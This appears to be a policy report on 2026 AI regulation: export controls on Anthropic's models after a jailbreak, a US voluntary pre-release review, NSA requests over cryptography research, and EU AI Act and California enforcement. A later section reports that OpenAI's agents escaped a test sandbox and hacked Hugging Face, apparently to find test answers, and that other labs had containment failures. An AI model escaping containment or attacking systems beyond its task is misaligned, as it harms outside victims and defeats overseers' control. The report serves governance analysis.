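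Lutnick gave other reasons for lifting the order. His letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. He also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Alignment with US interests is a much wider aim than fixing one jailbreak, and developers would have trouble knowing when they had achieved it.

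Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised computing power for government research and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

### Whether the order forced a useful repair

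No federal rule then required a developer to fix a jailbreak. Officials believed Anthropic had dismissed their concern, and the Lawfare commentary also says the company "blew them off". Eighteen days after the order, the company had blocked the technique and promised the government more access to its future models. Someone who thinks the danger was real can reasonably call that a success, and few legislatures could have achieved it as quickly.

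The repair was modest. The 99% figure applies to one technique, which produced results that Anthropic says people could get from other models without a jailbreak. If CAISI's researchers did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the new classifier did not turn an unsafe product into a safe one. The repair may also have taken much less than 18 days. Stamos said on 16 June that he believed Anthropic had already adjusted its classifier, but Fable was still offline two weeks later.

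A less drastic demand, such as a deadline of several days for the classifier, might also have worked. By its own side's account, Anthropic had complied when the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company. The administration reportedly allowed 90 minutes, so it is impossible to know whether more time would have been enough.

The commitments probably matter more than the classifier, since they apply to later models. They would let officials test safeguards before a release instead of learning about a weakness from an investor two days later. But Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the commitments partly expanded existing work. They also bind only Anthropic, so a rival with an equally capable model has no duty under them to report malicious activity.

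Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the last, because others could easily think of asking a model to fix some code. Such a scale could have given both sides a more definite basis for their arguments on 12 June. For now it is a proposal by the companies whose products would be rated, and officials would still have to decide what score justifies an order.

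### The dispute with the Defense Department

Many people doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order, because another part of the government had been fighting Anthropic for months. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version of Claude made for national security work. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet do such work safely and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

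The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

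Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), and the challenges went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had justified their actions in a single four-page memorandum. They later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only their claim that they could not trust the company.

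On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. It found by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that an AI model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that it was still pending in November.

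### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Neither court ruled on Lutnick's letter, and Hegseth's motives are weak evidence of Lutnick's. But Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and Sacks had earlier called the company "woke". Officials who spoke to Axios complained as much about Anthropic's manner as about its model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute, though that would not fix a software flaw.

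There is also evidence that the order was not punishment for the Pentagon dispute. A White House official told Axios that the dispute was completely unrelated, and the White House had led an effort to repair relations after it. If officials believed that only Anthropic's models had reached the Mythos level, they also had a reason to treat the company differently. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern was not confined to Anthropic, though a request is milder than an order backed by criminal penalties. The government also lifted the controls after 18 days, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been set on punishing the company.

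The public evidence shows that Anthropic was treated more harshly than other developers, but it does not prove retaliation. The government never gave outsiders enough information to judge whether Anthropic's model warranted this treatment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for that information on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. Their twelve questions included whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

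At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for CAISI, which has published no assessment of Fable. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order as they would an export licence application. Such a review would have taken longer, but it might have caught the mismatch between a rule about hostile countries' military intelligence and a ban on every foreigner.

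### The cost to allies and defenders

Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington then made Anthropic cut off America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

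IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued in reply to European talk of a "kill switch" that the order applied to foreigners probably because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and that Americans lost the models too. This is convincing about the government's intentions, but it would not reassure a European hospital, which would lose its model either way. The terms for restoring access did favour Americans. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

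The direct harm to defenders was probably limited. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Fable had been available for only three days, too short for many companies to build it into important systems. Stamos thought a sudden withdrawal of Opus 4.8 would have caused failures around the world. He expects customers to respond by keeping an open-weight model as a backup, since no government can switch off a copy they already hold. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If he is right, an order meant to keep dangerous abilities from China could increase demand for Chinese models, including some with weaker safeguards than Fable's.

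Stamos organised an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories soon afterwards, including security executives from Zoom, Adobe and Sophos and a principal engineer at Google. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed them to repair old code before attackers exploited it. They did not oppose regulation, but wanted it to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and enforced fairly and openly.

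Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. He had a point, given Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in developing exploits. Stamos himself says Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and is especially good at writing exploits. The letter is more persuasive about what Amazon got out of Fable than about what Mythos can do.

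### Critics on several sides

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said that Anthropic had invited such controls by campaigning for regulation, but he saw the order as a serious step towards politicising AI. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of stricter oversight objected that the government had chosen a voluntary framework for new models in its executive order of 2 June, then ten days later used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

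Anthropic objected to the procedure. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write a proper framework if the federal government intends to control whether frontier models are available.

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected further rules on frontier releases. He also said companies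 now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary framework.

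## The US review of new models after June 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at cyberattack and defence. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but kept them secret, so outsiders know little about how agencies apply the order.

### What the order provides

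In May Trump abandoned a draft order that would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order he signed allows up to 30 days. The text in the Federal Register puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the cyber defence agency CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, whose testers at CAISI had done most of the earlier work with developers.

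The agencies first build the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government can choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

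The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when it goes on general sale. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access. A company that took every step could wait well over a month before selling to the public.

As written, the trigger depends on a model's capabilities and applies to any developer, whether a start-up or OpenAI. The section on frontier models does not mention computing power, revenue or nationality, and it treats models that anyone can download the same as those that run only on a company's servers. But the trigger covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

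The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This could help the small banks that had no access to Mythos, if it gets funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

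The clause against mandatory licensing provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing scheme. It does not take away powers that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. A further clause, standard in executive orders, states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could complain but could not sue under the order.

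### GPT-5.6 and later models

The government used the approach before the framework was ready. On 26 June, more than a month before the agencies' deadline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna). It had already shown officials its plans and what the models could do. "At their request", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were.

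The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a stronger government role, with officials approving each customer's access. It calls this the first frontier launch by an American company under a government-managed access list. By contrast, a company that only tells officials who its customers are still chooses them itself. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear which account is right.

Officials had reason to take an interest in Sol, since OpenAI said its largest gains were in cybersecurity. They had less reason to delay Terra, which OpenAI rated about level with GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. But OpenAI planned to make all three versions generally available only after the preview, so the request seems to have held back at least one model that added little to what attackers could already buy.

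OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026). It was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The delay was less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, whose customers lost models they were already using.

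OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, and no known law required it to agree. But on 26 June Fable 5 was still offline, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it turned the model back on for everyone. OpenAI's executives had just seen what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative, so their consent is weak evidence of what developers would do if they felt free to refuse.

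A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials to go over it. Three people familiar with the talks said the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covered and who had seen it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

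It is harder to establish whether agencies have used the framework. Google said on 21 July that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but officials had not yet finished the rules. On 1 September OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) does not attribute this limit to the framework. The public record of government involvement in 2026 releases therefore includes an order, requests and companies' own choices.

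| Model | Date | What happened | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June | Both went offline; access returned in stages | Export-control order |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | June–July | Trusted partners had it for 13 days before general release | Government request |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | July | Government had access before release | Company's cooperation |
| Astra (OpenAI) | September | Trusted testers were to get the strongest cyber functions first | Unclear |
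| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September | White House reportedly asked the companies to keep them from British testers until US officials had tested them | Government request |

The list may leave out the most important decisions. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name. The executive order gives officials no power to do this, so if he is right, either the companies gave in to requests or officials relied on other laws or the threat of using them.

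The intelligence agencies' role has also become more formal. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Clayton's office oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice.

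### Whether the review amounts to a licence

A licensing law forbids an activity until an official permits it. The framework doesn't fit that definition, because a developer may release a model without taking part. Conner still calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already referred to an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, when the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol.

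Whether their description is accurate depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The evidence so far is not reassuring. Anthropic may have been such a company, though accounts differ on whether it refused to delay Fable 5, and it lost both models within days. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, mentioned his bureau's "tools" to Congress in reference to companies that stayed out of the framework, a remark that a developer's lawyer would have to take seriously.

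Law firms commented on the scheme in June 2026. The full title of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. It also said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. This advice would make sense even for a company that was happy to take part, so it does not prove that anyone felt forced.

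Developers would in some ways be better off under a real licensing law, which would normally set out what an applicant must show and how long officials have to decide. An applicant could also usually challenge a refusal in court. A developer that hands over a model under the framework has no published standard to cite if officials ask for changes. If officials merely ask it to wait, there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

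The first argument for the framework is that it is limited. It covers only cyber abilities, and its 30-day window is a third as long as the one in the earlier draft. The Congressional Research Service says it stops short of formal licensing or preclearance. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction" in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

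Another advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. OpenAI went from preview to general release in less than two weeks, and the government did not need to wait for Congress to agree on a threshold. A mandatory scheme would also invite lawsuits over whether the government may restrict the publication of software, which a request largely avoids. If the danger is real but may last only until defenders have repaired their systems, a short voluntary delay is a reasonable response.

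These are good arguments for a short review, but they do not show that companies consent freely. GPT-5.6's launch looked most like licensing, if officials did approve each customer, as Bloomberg reported. Google's early sharing of 3.5 Flash Cyber looks much more like ordinary cooperation. If the government has in fact rejected several models, it would be hard to deny that the review is a form of licensing, since "rejecting" a model normally means that its maker is not free to sell it.

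### Secrecy, small developers and open models

The benchmark may need to stay classified so that nobody can copy its attacks or train a model specifically to pass it, but that reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish who makes decisions, how long they take and how they protect a company's secrets without revealing any test. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

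Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also wants the White House to publish the rules. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, although its reports on Chinese models were appearing again in July.

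Small developers have the most to lose from this secrecy. The order lets any of them ask whether a model qualifies, but a company outside the talks does not know what it would be agreeing to. Microsoft can send staff to Washington to read the terms before it plans its next release, while a start-up may not learn about the process until an official calls. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which matter a great deal to a start-up whose model is almost its only asset.

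Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so size alone did not decide who could take part. Stan complains that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open models, took part, but it is one of the world's largest companies and can hardly represent small research groups.

The choice of trusted partners could create another advantage. The Register points out that the order gives the administration a role in deciding who joins programmes like Project Glasswing. A security company with early access to a covered model can repair its products before its rivals can, and so may sell more of them. No public evidence shows that officials have used this role to reward friendly companies, but such favouritism would be hard to detect without published criteria or a list of partners.

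Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would spare their developers a delay, but it would also make the rule depend partly on how a developer releases a model, rather than only on what the model can do.

Officials might reply that open models were less capable than the best American ones, that Chinese developers would probably not volunteer them, and that the NSA can download them like anyone else. These are fair points about most open models, but the exemption matters only for those that the NSA's test places above the threshold, since models below it would not need one. Early warning would be most useful for the models above the threshold, because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded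 them.

The moment may be close, given how Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in the July cyber tests. Even without the exemption, Moonshot might have ignored an invitation from the US government. An American open-weight developer with a similar model might have accepted one, but the exemption would remove the government's main occasion for inviting it.

Allied governments also did not know how the framework applied to them. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The dispute over British testers had by then made this a practical question.

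### The request to pause cryptography research

The executive order provides for access to models before release, and in the autumn officials reportedly made a request that extended to the earlier research stage. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. If someone finds a much easier method, every system that depends on the same problem becomes weaker at once. Software makers can patch flaws like the ones Mythos found, but people would have to replace the encryption to fix this kind of weakness.

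The New York Times reported on 3 December that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei adds that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government about faster progress than it expected. He writes that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

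VandeHei could not say whether every company had paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The account of the request therefore still depends on unnamed people, although two news organisations have published versions of it.

The companies' own findings are better established. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat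 to the public.

The statement does not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, but it argues against pausing. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also reads this as opposition to restricting American companies' work.

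The case for a pause is stronger here than the case for delaying another chatbot, because replacing encryption across the internet takes much longer than installing a patch. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what they found, expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 and plan to move critical systems sooner. A hospital or water company will probably need longer. If continuing the research would produce a complete attack that a spy could copy, stopping early would keep that attack from existing while others replace their encryption.

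But the same research also shows defenders how urgent the work is and which systems to replace first, and the public knows neither. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Johnson describes how, without clear information, people spread rumours that common forms of encryption had already collapsed. Withholding the method is easy to justify, but a bank deciding what to replace first would at least want to know which standards to worry about.

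A request to two or three companies also leaves everyone else free to continue. A university group or a foreign developer with a similar model could make the same discovery. A general rule could require any developer that finds a weakness in widely used encryption to report it privately and protect the details. OpenAI and Anthropic say they did both without such a rule, but officials can't be sure the next developer will.

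That cooperation counts against Leicht and Phillips-Robins's prediction that developers would hesitate to report dangerous abilities. Two companies reported discoveries that outsiders had not yet seen, including the one that had lost its models in June. VandeHei dates the first private conversations to the summer, so the government had months to prepare its warning. The case is an imperfect test because the companies also depend on encryption and wanted help getting others to replace it. A company might be less forthcoming about an ability that threatened only its right to sell a model.

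The executive order would have helped little here. It lets developers show the government a model before release, but the danger came from what researchers had learned from models kept inside the companies. Delaying a release would not have stopped a spy from stealing the researchers' notes.

### Proposals in Congress

A statute would at least last longer than an executive order. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 contained some similar tasks, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another president could also rescind Executive Order 14409.

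The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or officials have too little time to find the dangers. It asks Congress to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. Compulsory tests would address developers' refusal to take part, but would not by themselves make the criteria broad enough or the review long enough. A review period set by law would also be harder to change than one set in a framework.

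The briefing mentions two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. As its title suggests, it is mainly about discrimination, so it would not replace a review of whether a model can break into a network. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to such a review, outlining rules on transparency and assessment, along with security testing of frontier models. A discussion draft invites comments before anyone introduces a bill, so much of what a developer would need to know could still change.

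By contrast, the bill that the House passed in January would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. That could give the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis for restricting access to a model like Fable 5. Unless Congress added criteria and a right to challenge decisions, officials could still restrict one company at a time and give their reasons in a private letter.

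## The EU AI Act and California's law: general duties put to use

While Congress considered proposals, the European Union and California already had laws in force that imposed general duties on frontier developers. The first difficult case under both laws came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. By December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. California officials had concluded that their law did not require OpenAI to report its attack on the company Hugging Face, and the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI under older laws.

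### What the AI Act requires of developers

Much of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, from sorting job applications to the "nudification" apps that the EU banned in December 2026. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The chapter binds any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each provider must keep technical documentation, explain the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

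Providers have heavier duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach this threshold, which may be before training ends. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the further duties as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and taking cybersecurity measures. Under Article 55, providers must assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling and using it.

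The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers the Act's most serious weakness. A provider must reduce cyber risk, but neither the Act nor the compliance guidance specifies by how much, by what means or how to measure the reduction. In Kaplow's terms, this part of the Act is a standard, so officials will have to decide case by case what it requires.

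The guidance is firmer on deadlines. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, gives a company five days to make a first report once it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code.

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. A simple majority of the panel can send an alert about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. An alert can lead the Commission to question the provider, evaluate the model or place it under the heavier duties.

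The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Act also allows fines for ignoring a formal request for information or giving a misleading answer, so the Commission can press a company for facts before proving that the company broke any safety duty.

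### What the duties meant for Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, so it is unclear whether the model was on the EU market. Under the Act, a model supplied in the course of business counts as on the market even if the customer pays nothing, so Anthropic could not avoid the duties just by limiting the number of users or giving them free credits. But the duties applied only if someone in the EU received the model. Eurozone banks had no access in early May, and the expansion in June reached some EU institutions. Just Security treats the Act as binding on Mythos from the start, though the argument is easier to make from June.

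If the Act did apply, Anthropic had to assess what Mythos could do to computer networks and reduce the danger. It had arguably done both by testing the model and holding it back from general release. Another company might have decided that a few filters were enough, and the Act set no numerical standard that officials could have used to challenge that decision. The Commission also could not have stopped a general release in April, because its power to restrict models would not take effect for another four months.

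The delay also mattered when reports emerged later in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models, as Just Security recounts. The Act requires providers to keep systemic-risk models secure, and a regulator would normally want to know how the intruders got in. The Commission could ask Anthropic, but it could not yet penalise the company for declining to answer.

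California's law had been fully in force since January. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessments, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Anthropic's system card for Mythos covers most of the same topics.

California's law also requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. This duty applies before release, so it could have brought Mythos to a regulator's attention during the six weeks of internal use before Anthropic announced it. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

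### The summer incidents and the Commission's response

OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of their hacking skills. To measure their full ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned it might have the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack another company.

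Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's disclosure followed, and by 24 August Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also disclosed containment failures, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The institute is a government tester, so laws that bind developers would not require it to report anything.

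The Commission began by talking with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) appeared on 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The companies may therefore not have thought the Act obliged them to report the incidents.

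On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests to a special meeting of the scientific panel. The Commission had called the meeting to discuss loss of control over models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The requests covered security (including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Five days later in Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

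Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Virkkunen's description is right, the Commission also questioned companies that had disclosed nothing, which rarely happens when a government monitors a single model.

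On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", and neither company commented immediately (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

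At least one victim may be European. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. That would help show that the matter concerns Europe. But the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the whole Union, and hijacking one website has a far smaller effect. The Commission would have to argue that the incident revealed a much larger danger.

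### The dispute over research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers who spoke to Euronews in October doubted that the Act could cover them. The Commission's likely answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

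The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before a developer has finished training. Lawmakers also excluded "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this is the weakest of the three arguments because OpenAI meant to test its agents in a closed environment and failed to do so.

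The Commission may have a stronger argument in OpenAI's case. The company has said the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. Trusted partners had been using Sol since 26 June, and it went on general sale on 9 July. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it is harder to apply to Sol than to the unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that it was running an experiment with special settings, not supplying a product, and that access for a few partners outside Europe would not put Sol on the EU market.

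Exempting research makes sense because developers have to test dangerous abilities, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may run fewer or easier tests. The Hugging Face attack undermined a second possible reason, the reasonable assumption that a model in a laboratory harms nobody outside it. If the exemption covers such attacks, the Act is weakest in the months when a developer has its most capable model and runs it with the fewest safeguards.

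The exemption does not make hacking legal, since research must still comply with other EU law and member states' computer crime laws. But a prosecutor would ask who committed an offence against a particular victim. To prevent another escape, it is more useful to ask how a company contains all its models, which the Commission can do.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles it and has the same thresholds for training and revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

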